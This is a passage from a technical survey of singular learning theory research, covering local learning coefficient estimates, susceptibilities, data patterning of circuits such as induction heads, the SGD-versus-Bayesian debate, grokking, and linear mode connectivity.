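An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, the name "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley" for the language model. Once the name has appeared in a text, an induction head can predict "urs" after the next "D". The induction head relies on previous-token heads in the first layer, and together these heads form the induction circuit.

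The estimated LLC fell during the language model's third stage and the regression model's third and fourth, although both models kept improving on typical text or problems. The reason for the language model's fall remains unclear. In the regression model, many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero during those stages, which made the output insensitive to many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the fall. If so, that part reflects the same kind of local degeneracy that idle units create, on a larger scale.

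When each model was run with five different seeds, the first four stages of the language model and all five stages of the regression model appeared every time. Two curvature measures, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, showed only one of the four boundaries between the regression model's stages.

The exact boundaries, however, depend on how much one smooths the curve, and the researchers searched for matching changes after setting the boundaries. The data also stayed the same throughout each run, so the experiment links degeneracy to what a network has learned but doesn't test whether different data would produce different degeneracy. In the published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), Hoogland and colleagues replaced "Drives" in the title with "and", and they call the result "suggestive evidence" in the abstract.

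### The same weights on different data

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied the same language model with two variants of the LLC. The weight-refined LLC varies the weights of one component and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen dataset instead of the training data. Researchers can also combine the two.

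For example, suppose we train the network ux₁ + vx₂ on a mixture of prose, where x₂ is always zero, and code, where x₁ is always zero. Then λ is 1 on the mixture and 1/2 on code alone, where it comes entirely from v. The refined LLC of v by itself is 1/2 on both the mixture and code, and 0 on prose.

Wang and colleagues first estimated the weight-refined LLC of all 16 attention heads during training. The curves started out similar and then diverged. An algorithm that grouped the heads using only the shapes of their curves recovered the types that the researchers had identified from the heads' behaviour, such as previous-token heads and induction heads.

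In the second layer, heads with higher estimates had memorised more multigrams, which are common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent. Heads with lower estimates tended to follow simple rules such as induction or bracket matching. All heads in the layer have the same number of weights, so size cannot explain the difference. This is some of the best evidence that simpler algorithms are more degenerate, though it comes from only a few heads.

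They then measured the heads on computer code from GitHub. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so they expected induction heads to have higher estimates on code than on the training mixture, and heads that had memorised phrases rare in code to have lower ones. The results matched both expectations. The model's two induction heads had nearly equal estimates on the training mixture, but one had a clearly higher estimate on code. When the researchers disabled each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most without the higher-scoring head involved more punctuation and special characters.

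Generic symmetries cannot explain why a head's estimate changes with the data, because the directions they make flat are flat on any data. But the higher estimates on code are unlikely to reflect a higher exact LLC. If code is part of the training mixture and the trained weights minimise the loss on every source separately, any change to the weights that barely raises the loss on the mixture must also barely raise it on code, so the exact LLC cannot be higher on code than on the mixture. A higher estimate must come from stronger curvature at finite precision, or from weights that are not at a minimum for code. In the example above, the curvature in the direction of v is twice as high on pure code as on an equal mixture, but λ is 1/2 on both.

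Wang and colleagues also made estimates on data generated by a one-layer transformer. This model can predict only simple multigrams, so the estimates indicate how much each head still encodes about them. During the stage when previous-token heads formed, these estimates began to fall relative to those on real text. The gap became especially large for some first-layer heads that had memorised multigrams, which suggested that these heads had stopped encoding some simple patterns and instead supported heads in the second layer.

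To test this idea, the researchers replaced what these first-layer heads sent to a bracket-matching head with average values. Late in training, this worsened predictions of nested closing brackets but had little effect on unnested ones. In this case, an estimate on special data led to the discovery of a circuit, and a separate method confirmed it.

### How a component responds to a small shift in the data

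Repeating the LLC estimate for every possible dataset would be slow. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the susceptibility, a quantity that predicts the effect of a small shift in the data without changing the data or retraining the network.

Suppose a fraction h of the data comes from a new source and the rest from the original one. For a component such as an attention head, let φ be the rise in the original loss when only that component's weights change. The average of φ over weights sampled near the trained network, written ⟨φ⟩, is the weight-refined LLC estimate divided by nβ. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ:

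χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

Here ΔL is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data, and Cov is the covariance over the sampled weights. Researchers can therefore sample weights once for each component and compute that component's response to any number of data shifts.

The new source can even be a single token y in a context x. If random changes to a head that raise the overall loss also tend to make y less likely, the head probably helps predict y. The susceptibility is then negative after subtracting the head's average, which Baker and colleagues call "expression". A positive value suggests that the head works against the prediction, which they call "suppression".

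They describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC, but the two can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a network with one weight w has a loss of w²/2 on the original data and 3w²/2 on the new source, and nβ = γ = 100. If 10% of the data comes from the new source, the curvature rises from 1 to 1.2, so the sampled weights stay closer to zero. Their average loss on the original data falls from 0.0025 to about 0.0023, so the susceptibility is negative. But the estimated LLC on the new mixture rises from 0.25 to about 0.27, because the new loss is steeper. The exact λ stays at 1/2 throughout. A susceptibility therefore measures how tightly the data constrain a component's weights, which can change even when the exact degeneracy doesn't.

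Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the same three-million-parameter language model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer separately. The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads and mostly distinguished the beginnings of words from their ends.

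The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated every head in the known induction circuit from all the others. On the data side, it contrasted induction patterns with word endings. This separation recurred in all four training runs examined. Per-token susceptibilities correlated very little with the model's loss on each token or with the effect of disabling a head, so they are not simply a restatement of either. Their accuracy still depends on the sampling, and Baker and colleagues say the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood.

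### Modes of the data and clusters in the model

Chen and Murfet's modes are one explanation of why some tokens have similar susceptibilities. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) define the modes by treating the probabilities q(y|x) as a table with one row for each context x and one column for each possible next token y. Singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of contexts with a pattern of continuations and has a strength, called its singular value.

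For example, suppose two equally common contexts end in a full stop. After the first, a capitalised word follows 90% of the time and a new line 10% of the time. After the second, a capitalised word follows 10% of the time and a new line 90% of the time. The first mode describes what the contexts have in common, an even split between the two continuations. The second mode describes how they differ, and is 0.8 times as strong. If both contexts had a 50–50 split, the second mode would have zero strength.

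Gordon and colleagues proved that a token's susceptibility is a sum over pairs of modes, minus a constant. Each term is the product of two numbers. The first measures how much the pair accounts for the token following its context, and depends only on the data. The second measures how strongly the component responds to the pair, and depends on both the data and the model. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities, if the model has learned to respond to those reasons. Tokens that differ only in a pattern the model has not learned may also have similar susceptibilities.

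They tested this picture on Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, using 780,000 tokens in context from 13 parts of the Pile. An algorithm linked tokens with similar susceptibilities, searched for groups with few links to the rest, and found 510 clusters. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 labeled each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens.

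The clusters reflect a token's role as well as its identity. Asterisks used for multiplication and for italics fall into different clusters, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" fall into the same cluster when they follow a subject. Other clusters contain months and seasons, prepositions, or the contents of closing HTML tags.

Two further comparisons suggest that the clustering method alone does not produce the clusters. Gordon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that are rarely active, and found a matching feature in Pythia-70M for 259 of the clusters (50.8%). The clusters also held together in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, where a clearly smaller share of links led out of them than out of random groups of tokens.

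However, all these models were trained on the Pile, so the comparison cannot separate features of language in general from features of this dataset. New searches in the larger models also found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Gordon and colleagues did not compute the modes of the Pile directly, which would require knowing the true probability of every continuation, and that is unknown. The claim that the clusters correspond to modes is therefore a hypothesis supported by a theorem about how such clusters could arise.

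### Which inputs depend on the same weights?

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use the same kind of sampling to compare inputs. They randomly change all the weights while keeping the overall loss low, and record the loss on each input. The loss kernel is the covariance between the losses on two inputs. If the same changes make the network worse at both, the covariance is positive, which suggests that the network processes the two inputs similarly.

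If two inputs depend on separate sets of weights, and the total loss splits in the same way, their covariance should be zero. Adam and colleagues checked this on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97 perfectly. Across 10,000 inputs, the covariances between the two tasks were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. They also summarised each input by how much its loss tended to rise under the changes. A single score derived from these summaries distinguished a random addition problem from a random division problem 93% of the time. However, each task used its own input symbols, so some of the weights were separate by design.

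They also applied the method to InceptionV1, using 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 classes. Animals separated from objects, and dogs, birds and insects formed their own regions. This arrangement resembled WordNet, the dictionary-based hierarchy that ImageNet uses to organise its classes. The same photographs produced no coherent pattern in the untrained network, so the images and architecture could not have produced the structure without training. Broad groups appeared early in training and finer ones later.

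The training labels come from the same hierarchy, so this result cannot show that the network discovered the categories from the images alone. Like the Pythia-1B bracket study, this one compares geometry with function without changing the training data.

### Changing the data to change a circuit

Susceptibilities measure how a network responds to a change in the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used them in reverse, choosing a response and calculating which change in the data should produce it.

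Let χ now be a table of susceptibilities with a row for each component and a column for each kind of data. A small change dh in the data mix changes the measured properties of the components by χ·dh. To bring about a target change, Wang and Murfet use

dh = χ⁺ · target,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, a substitute for the inverse that also exists when the table is not square. It gives the smallest change in the data that comes as close as possible to the target. If the data affect a component only weakly, the change has to be large, and some targets are out of reach.

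Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction circuit of the three-million-parameter language model. The second principal component already linked this circuit to a pattern in the data, so the formula reduced to reweighting tokens according to that component. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each setting.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of 1, models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, and with a weight of 4 they often had three. Weights of 2 and 4 also made the circuit form earlier. The researchers identified the heads by testing whether they attended to the right earlier token, so this result does not rely on LLC estimates or susceptibilities.

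Removing the induction tokens also changed the model's responses to numbers, word endings and opening brackets. All the altered settings gave a higher loss on ordinary text than a weight of 1. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

The experiment shows that the training data control whether this circuit forms. It is weaker evidence that susceptibilities are needed to control it. Training that does not reward predicting repeated sequences does little to favor induction, and none of the four settings selected repeated sequences by a simple rule.

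Wang and Murfet also deliberately altered the training text in two ways. In maps of the original model's susceptibilities, long runs of spaces form a protruding region that they call a fin. When they trained a model on text with these runs shortened, the fin lost its shape, even in a map drawn with the original text. For another model, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a new fin appeared. They drew this map with the altered text, so some of the difference may come from the text they measured rather than from what the model learned.

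### Choosing between two algorithms

For their second, more ambitious target, Wang and Murfet used a task from earlier work by Li and colleagues, in which a transformer decides whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data contain no strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. A model can therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by just counting. On the omitted strings, a model that checks nesting answers correctly, while one that only counts wrongly accepts them.

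Both solutions have essentially zero training loss, so a Bayesian learner with enough data would favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet set out to change which one that was. They computed susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 existing models, then compared the three models that behaved most like nesting with the three that behaved most like counting. Two types of string stood out:

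- **Almost nested:** a correctly nested string with two extra closing parentheses at the end, such as "(())))".
- **Almost equal:** a string with two parentheses too many of one kind, in which closing parentheses tend to come first, such as "))(())".

Wang and Murfet predicted that more almost-nested strings would raise the LLC of nesting models, and that more almost-equal strings would raise the LLC of counting models. The correct answer for both types of string is "not nested", and both algorithms give it. They made two new training sets, one by replacing over a third of the incorrect strings with almost-nested ones, and the other by replacing about two-thirds with almost-equal ones. They measured the LLCs of 15 existing models on each dataset and trained 100 new models on each, using 10 seeds and 10 orderings of the data.

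| Training data | Estimated LLC of existing models, compared with the original data | Mean accuracy of new models on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | — | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Higher for nesting models, almost unchanged for counting models | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Lower for both, especially for nesting models | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 models learned to count. With more almost-equal strings, mean accuracy rose from 0.310 to 0.497, so nesting became more common but not reliable. The two replacements had opposite effects, so replacing many examples cannot by itself explain these results.

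The second prediction about the LLC was wrong, although the retrained models still shifted in the intended direction. The LLC of counting models fell instead of rising, but the LLC of nesting models fell further, which made nesting relatively more favourable. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method based on small changes. Another possible reason is that the susceptibilities track the loss on the original data, while the researchers measured the LLCs on the new data. As in the one-weight example, the two can move in opposite directions.

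In both cases, the new models shifted towards the algorithm whose relative LLC had improved, as the theory predicts, but these are only two cases. The new strings could also have influenced learning in a more ordinary way. They don't favor switching once a model has fully learned either algorithm, but earlier in training they may favor a rough version of one over a rough version of the other.

The LLC estimates had low precision. With the settings used here (nβ = 100 and γ = 500), a direction needs a curvature of 5 to contribute half of its maximum in the quadratic formula. The estimates therefore probably reflect total curvature more than the number of constrained directions. The measured geometry changed with the data, but it is unclear how much of that change was in degeneracy in the strict sense.

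### Which links from data to structure have researchers tested?

These experiments test parts of the chain that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose in *You Are What You Eat*, which runs from the data through the loss landscape and training to the network's internal structure, and then to its behavior in new situations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also expect stronger patterns in the data to affect the network more. Earlier researchers had found, for example, that deep linear networks learn the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first and most reliably.

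They consider the chain important because most alignment methods work by changing the training data. Two networks can perform equally well on that data and still behave differently elsewhere, as the nesting and counting models do. Developers who look only at training performance would not know which of the two they had.

The evidence is much stronger for some links than for others:

| Link | Evidence | Type of test |
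|---|---|---|
| Data to measured geometry | The same weights give different estimates on code and on the altered bracket datasets | Intervention on the data, with the weights fixed |
| Data to internal structure | Reweighting tokens prevents or strengthens the induction circuit | Intervention on the data, with retraining |
| Data to behaviour on new inputs | Altered bracket datasets change how models treat the omitted strings | Intervention on the data, with retraining |
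| Geometry to internal structure | LLC plateaus coincide with new abilities, and heads with similar LLC curves have similar roles | Correlation |
| Geometry to the outcome of training | Bracket models shift towards the algorithm whose relative LLC improves | Correlation across two interventions on the data |
| Internal structure to behaviour | Disabling heads worsens specific predictions | Intervention on the network |

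Changing the data changes both the geometry and the learned structure, but this does not establish that the geometry causes the structure. The data also change the gradients at every step of training, which could produce both effects. In the bracket task, the researchers inferred the algorithm from the models' answers on the omitted strings and did not inspect the internal structure of the retrained models.

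Testing the middle link would require changing the geometry while keeping the data and the available functions the same. Ziyin's experiments on removing symmetries came close, since sparse and low-rank solutions disappeared when the symmetry did, but that degeneracy came from the architecture. No experiment described here has done the same for degeneracy that comes from the data, which is harder to isolate because the usual way to remove it is to change the data.

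## Does gradient descent favour degenerate solutions?

Degeneracy can shape what a network learns only if training responds to it. Singular learning theory proves that Bayesian learning responds to degeneracy. In practice, researchers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes small steps to reduce the loss on random batches of data. How far the Bayesian result applies to SGD is an open question.

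### The Bayesian trade-off

A Bayesian learner compares regions of parameter space by their free energy. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the region's parameters give to the data, weighted by how plausible each parameter was beforehand. Around a solution with training loss L and local learning coefficient λ, the free energy after n examples is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

A region whose free energy is lower by ΔF is e^ΔF times as probable. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ is more probable. A more complex solution, with a higher λ but a lower loss, becomes more probable once n times the difference in loss exceeds log n times the difference in λ.

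For example, suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and λ = 20, while a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 60. With 10,000 examples, the lower loss adds 100 to the log odds in favour of the complex solution, but its higher λ subtracts 368, so the simple solution is far more probable. With 100,000 examples, the figures are 1,000 and 461, and the complex solution is far more probable. The two are equally probable at about 42,600 examples. The switch is abrupt, because the next 1,000 examples multiply the odds in favour of the complex solution by more than 8,000.

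### SGD on four small landscapes

In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer (2024) tested whether SGD favours the same solutions as the posterior. The models predict f(w)·x, where f is a polynomial in one or two parameters, and are trained on noisy data. Their loss landscapes are simple enough to compare many SGD runs from random starting points with the exact posterior.

| Landscape | Posterior as data increase | SGD |
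|---|---|---|
| One parameter, with a bowl-shaped minimum and a degenerate one | Concentrates on the degenerate minimum | Almost all runs moved to the degenerate minimum if the steps were large enough |
| One parameter, with two degenerate minima, one flatter than the other | Concentrates on the flatter minimum | No run left the less degenerate minimum |
| Two parameters, with a line of minima that is curved across its width and contains one more degenerate point | Spreads along the line, then concentrates at the point | Runs zigzagged along the line towards the point, slowing down as they approached |
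| The same, but with no curvature across the line either | Concentrates at the point | Runs stopped where they reached the line |

In the first landscape, the share of runs still in the bowl fell exponentially. A run escaped when an unusual batch pushed it far up the side of the bowl and the next steps carried it over the barrier. The escape rate depended mostly on the step size and the sharpness of the bowl, and only slightly on the batch size. Runs escaped more easily from a sharper bowl, even though making the bowl sharper also raised the barrier.

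In the second landscape, more runs did end at the flatter minimum, but only because its wider basin contained more of the starting points. The other runs stayed at the sharper minimum even with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next. In the fourth landscape, no barrier separated the runs from the most degenerate point, yet their distance from it stayed constant.

### Why degenerate points are sticky

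We can explain these results by calculating the gradient for one example. Suppose the right answer is 0 plus random noise e, so the loss on the example is ½(f(w)x − e)². Its gradient is

(f(w)x − e) · x · ∇f(w),

where ∇f(w) lists how fast f changes with each parameter. At a solution, f(w) = 0, so the gradient is −e·x·∇f(w), and the noise can push the weights only along ∇f. If x² averages 1, the Hessian at the solution is the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ, so the loss also curves only along ∇f. SGD noise is therefore zero in exactly the directions where the curvature is zero.

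For f = w, the loss is a bowl and ∇f is always 1, so the noise keeps moving the weight even at the minimum. For f = w², the loss is proportional to w⁴ and ∇f = 2w. At w = 0.01, the noise is 50 times weaker than in the bowl, and the average downhill gradient is 0.000002 instead of 0.01. With infinitely small steps, moving from w = 1 to w = 0.01 takes 4.6 units of time in the bowl and about 2,500 for f = w².

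Part of this extends to ordinary networks through the chain rule. Each weight's gradient is the error in the output multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that weight, so a weight with no first-order effect on the output gets no gradient from any batch, even where the loss is high. For example, if the network uvx starts at u = v = 0 and the target output is x, every gradient is zero and the weights never change.

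On these landscapes, SGD and the posterior both favour degenerate minima over bowl-shaped ones, SGD because its noise fades near degenerate points and the posterior because the volume of good parameters is larger there. SGD may therefore not settle in the minimum with the lower λ when both candidates are degenerate. Corlouer notes that the link between noise and curvature has been proved only for models that are linear in their inputs, and that training of large language models usually stops before it reaches a minimum.

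### Does noise do the same in larger networks?

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, found that gradient noise draws large networks towards simpler subnetworks with sparse or low-rank weights. These subnetworks correspond to sets of parameters that SGD cannot leave once it enters, like those created by the mirror symmetries that Ziyin studied.

*SGD vs GD*, by Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion, separates the effect of the noise from that of the gradient in a two-layer linear network, using continuous-time versions of SGD and gradient descent. Plain gradient descent preserves the weights' initial rank, while SGD with label noise reduces it from any starting point. Lower rank can mean a lower LLC, as in the earlier 4 × 4 network with target zero.

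In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) offer a more general theory that models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are hard to reach. With reasonable settings, if SGD settles into a stable distribution locally, that distribution is effectively the Bayesian posterior at a different temperature, corrected for how hard each place is to reach. The correction matters in Corlouer's second and fourth landscapes, where SGD practically cannot reach the point with the highest posterior probability.

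### Does a low λ imply good generalisation?

Even if SGD behaved exactly like a Bayesian learner, a preference for low λ might not explain why neural networks do well on new data. The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse makes this objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), arguing that a learner's preferences depend on its prior and its parameter-to-function map, and that the theory abstracts away from both. A low λ means that a function is easy to specify in a particular architecture. It predicts good performance only if the functions that are easy to specify there are also common in the world.

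Skalse's example is a model that learns polynomials of degree four using 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the single data point (1, 1). Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because it leaves more parameters free to vary. If so, the learner would favour x⁴ over the constant function, which seems simplest.

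Murfet replied that he was not sure which function had the lower λ. Watanabe's rules give λ = 5/2 for all five functions if the data determine the whole polynomial. The loss then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. The coefficients share no parameters, and each adds 1/2 to λ whether or not its correct value is zero. Only the multiplicity m differs. Its maximum is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so x⁴ is more degenerate, but only by a logarithmic factor.

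A small change to the model repairs the argument. If the model is ax⁴ + b³, then λ = 2/3 for the function x⁴, because b is at zero and its error contributes b⁶, while λ = 1 for the constant function 1. Murfet accepted that such models exist. He replied that λ measures how many bits a learner needs to refine parameters that are already almost right, which depends on the architecture, and that it was never meant to measure the complexity of a function by itself.

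Murfet also objected to reading the theory as a statement about large flat regions. Making a region a thousand times larger lowers its free energy by log 1000, or about 7, regardless of the amount of data. Lowering λ by 1 reduces the free energy by about 14 with a million examples, and by more as the number of examples grows.

In the same exchange, Murfet said he thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all. He agreed that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data, and Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet also conceded that some popular accounts had encouraged readers to think the theory explained both.

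The theorem that expected error falls as λ/n does not close this gap. It assumes the model can represent the true distribution and gives the rate at which the learner approaches that distribution. While the data are too few to rule out wrong functions, λ can equally favour one of them.

Several commenters defended a link between low λ and simplicity in neural networks specifically. One called the polynomial example pathological because it lacks the local degeneracies that appear when a network learns a simple function. Another argued that if a network with three hidden units generated the data, a network with four would have a spare unit and therefore a lower λ, as in the example with two tanh units. Skalse thought that the link probably holds, but that it is an extra assumption about neural networks, and that once we make it, we no longer need the theory to explain generalisation.

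Skalse's explanation is that simple functions correspond to exponentially more parameter settings, and that SGD picks roughly at random among the settings that fit the data. Skalse therefore does not object to treating SGD as Bayesian. Murfet thinks the gap between SGD and Bayesian inference is larger.

Skalse also doubted that the places where valleys of solutions cross would dominate the posterior in real networks. The loss min(|x|, |y|) has the same cross of minima as x²y², but the region where its loss is below a small tolerance has arms of constant width. If x and y range from −1 to 1, only about 10% of that region's area lies within 0.1 of the centre in each coordinate, at any small tolerance. For x²y², the share is 42% at a tolerance of 0.000001 and approaches 100% as the tolerance shrinks. The difference arises because min(|x|, |y|) is not analytic, and the loss of a ReLU network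 need not be analytic either.

### Does λ fall when a network groks?

Some networks fit their training examples early but get other examples right only much later, a delay called grokking. Grokking is a useful test because the training loss is already close to zero when the network improves on the other examples, so the difference in λ should matter most then.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, propose that the network moves from a memorising region with a higher LLC to a generalising region with a lower one. They trained networks with one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs, to add numbers modulo a prime. In the main experiment, they used the prime 53 and 1,024 hidden units, and averaged the results over 100 seeds.

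Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once. The estimated LLC then rose to a peak and declined while accuracy on unseen sums increased sharply. The estimates used only training data, yet they tracked an improvement that training accuracy did not show. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues followed a similar path during the transition, but afterwards it rose again while the estimated LLC kept falling until it levelled off. In this case, therefore, the LLC estimates did not just measure total curvature.

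Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the exact LLC, but these do not predict the fall, and the evidence for it comes from the measured curves. For this network, the formula for memorisation gives between about 2,800 and 27,000, while the one for the generalising solution gives about 81,000. The comparison is unfair because the memorisation formula holds the first layer's weights fixed and so counts fewer parameters. The figure of 81,000 is obtained by subtracting one rescaling per hidden unit from the network's 162,816 parameters and halving the result. It assumes no further degeneracy, and Cullen and colleagues present it as a reference value, noting that a solution with fewer distinct units would have a lower LLC.

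The free-energy formula cannot explain the timing either. In the Bayesian example above, the preferred solution changed because n increased, but during grokking the dataset stays the same. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the LLC to identify which region a Bayesian learner would prefer, and leave the timing to be explained by training dynamics. These include weight decay, which could cause both the fall in the LLC estimates and the better generalisation.

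It is also unknown whether the algorithm that networks learn for this task is the one with the lowest LLC. Levine poses a related open problem for the same type of network, which is whether every exact fit with the lowest LLC near a trigonometric solution like the one described earlier uses a single frequency in each active unit. The smallest case worth studying is addition modulo 5 with nine hidden units.

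### When the flattest region is a trap

Large training steps also steer networks towards flat regions, even without random noise. If the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so training can settle only where the curvature is lower.

Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, designed a method that keeps the step size close to the largest at which gradient descent still converges. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 images at a time and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. With squared error and K classes, the sharpness cannot be lower than 2/K, because the last layer's biases alone contribute that much.

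Some runs reached this point within 100 steps and then made almost no progress. Their loss stayed near 0.09, the loss of a network that predicts 0.1 for each of the ten classes. The gradients in the hidden layers had shrunk to around 0.0001, and more than 95% of the units in at least one layer output approximately zero. These points were saddles rather than minima, since the loss still curved downward in some directions.

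Galli and colleagues then limited the step size to less than K, which allows training to pass through slightly sharper valleys. This made failed runs succeed, often with better test accuracy than another method for choosing step sizes achieved. The researchers say larger experiments would be needed to confirm the comparison, because the datasets were small.

Sharpness measures only the steepest direction, so these results do not directly test a preference for low λ. They do show that much larger networks, like the small landscapes, have regions where gradient descent gets stuck. A Bayesian learner with enough data would leave such a region because the term nL penalises its high loss. Gradient descent can remain there because the gradients leading out of it are almost zero.

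### Opposing staircases

Levine proposes testing the connection between the two kinds of learning on linear networks, whose training equations have exact solutions. If a two-layer linear network starts from small, suitably aligned weights, it learns the independent components of its target separately. The learned strength a of a component with true strength s grows at a rate proportional to a(s − a), so it stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off at s.

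For example, suppose the true strengths are 1 and 0.5 and both learned strengths start at 0.001. The stronger component is half learned after about 3.5 of the equation's time constants, and the weaker one after about 6.2. The loss falls from 1.25 to 0.25, pauses, and then falls to 0. Each pause occurs near a saddle where the network has learned only the strongest components.

The open problem "Opposing staircases" is whether a measure of complexity rises as the loss descends these steps. This would match the Bayesian trade-off, in which a lower loss can make up for a higher λ. But the LLC is defined only at a minimum. Near a saddle, many points have a lower loss, so the volume of points whose loss is no more than a small margin higher does not shrink to zero as the margin does. Part of the problem is therefore to find the right definition.

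Levine suggests measuring the volume of points whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and using the exponent of ε in that volume. In the smallest case, this exponent falls from the saddle to the solutions, when it should rise. For the network uvx with a non-zero target sx, the loss near the saddle at u = v = 0 is approximately s² − 2suv. The volume within ε is proportional to ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the solutions, where uv = s, it is 1/2.

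The candidate also cannot exceed 1 at any saddle, however large the network, because the points with the same loss as the saddle form a surface with only one dimension fewer than the whole space. A different definition may behave better. Levine also suggests a numerical test that runs the standard LLC estimator along a simulated staircase, since the estimator returns a value at saddles as well as at minima.

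## Do random seed, batch order and data mix change which structure is learned?

When several solutions fit the data equally well, the loss alone cannot determine which one a training run reaches. In the bracket task, for example, the same training data produced some models that check nesting and others that only count. The outcome can also depend on the initial weights, the order of the examples and the data mix.

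The data mix changes the loss landscape, whereas the initial weights and batch order do not. The mix is often an accident of how the data was collected, such as how much computer code someone gathered, but it is also part of the distribution the network learns to model.

### Moving in a straight line between two networks

To compare two trained networks of the same architecture, researchers often move the weights in a straight line from one to the other and measure the loss along the way. The barrier is the largest rise in loss above that of the two endpoints. If it is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. Curved paths are less informative, because a path of nearly constant loss can join even standard image classifiers trained from different initial weights.

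Two networks can compute the same function even when there is a loss barrier between them. Suppose a network has two ReLU units with outgoing weights of 1, and the target is |x|. Network A has incoming weights 1 and −1, so it computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|. Network B has incoming weights −1 and 1, so it computes the same sum in the opposite order. Halfway between their weights, both incoming weights are zero, so the output is always zero. If the loss is mean squared error and x² averages 1, the loss rises from 0 at A to 1 at the midpoint, then falls back to 0 at B.

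A zero barrier also doesn't prove that two networks compute the same function. In the thermometer example, x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the data. If the right answer is x₁, the network ux₁ + vx₂ can use only the first thermometer (u = 1, v = 0) or only the second (u = 0, v = 1). Every point on the line between these solutions has u + v = 1, so the loss is zero all along it. The two networks would still give different outputs if someone moved one thermometer to a warmer room.

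### Batch order matters most at the start

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether batch order changes the region that training reaches (*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, 2019). They made two copies of an untrained image classifier, trained each with a different batch order, and measured the barrier in classification error between them. The copies also received different random alterations of the images, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of batch order.

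Only the smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, had almost no barrier. For the four larger ones, error on the path between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Frankle and colleagues then trained each network for a while before copying it, and looked for the point after which the barrier stayed below two percentage points.

| Network | Images | Share of training after which order no longer created a barrier |
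|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These figures use error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 took longer to become stable, and Inception-v3 did not become stable within the range tested. The result does not depend on later copies having less time to drift apart. When Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for a full-length run from the point of copying, the barriers were the same.

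Frankle and colleagues removed most of the weights from trained networks, reset the remaining ones to earlier values and trained them again. The smallest resulting networks reached full accuracy only if they were stable in this sense, with different batch orders leading them to the same linearly connected region.

Networks in the same region can still make different predictions. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time. For each source, they trained a 14-layer network 100 times on CIFAR-10 and compared the predictions.

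| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Batch order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random alterations of the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in the graphics processor's software | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
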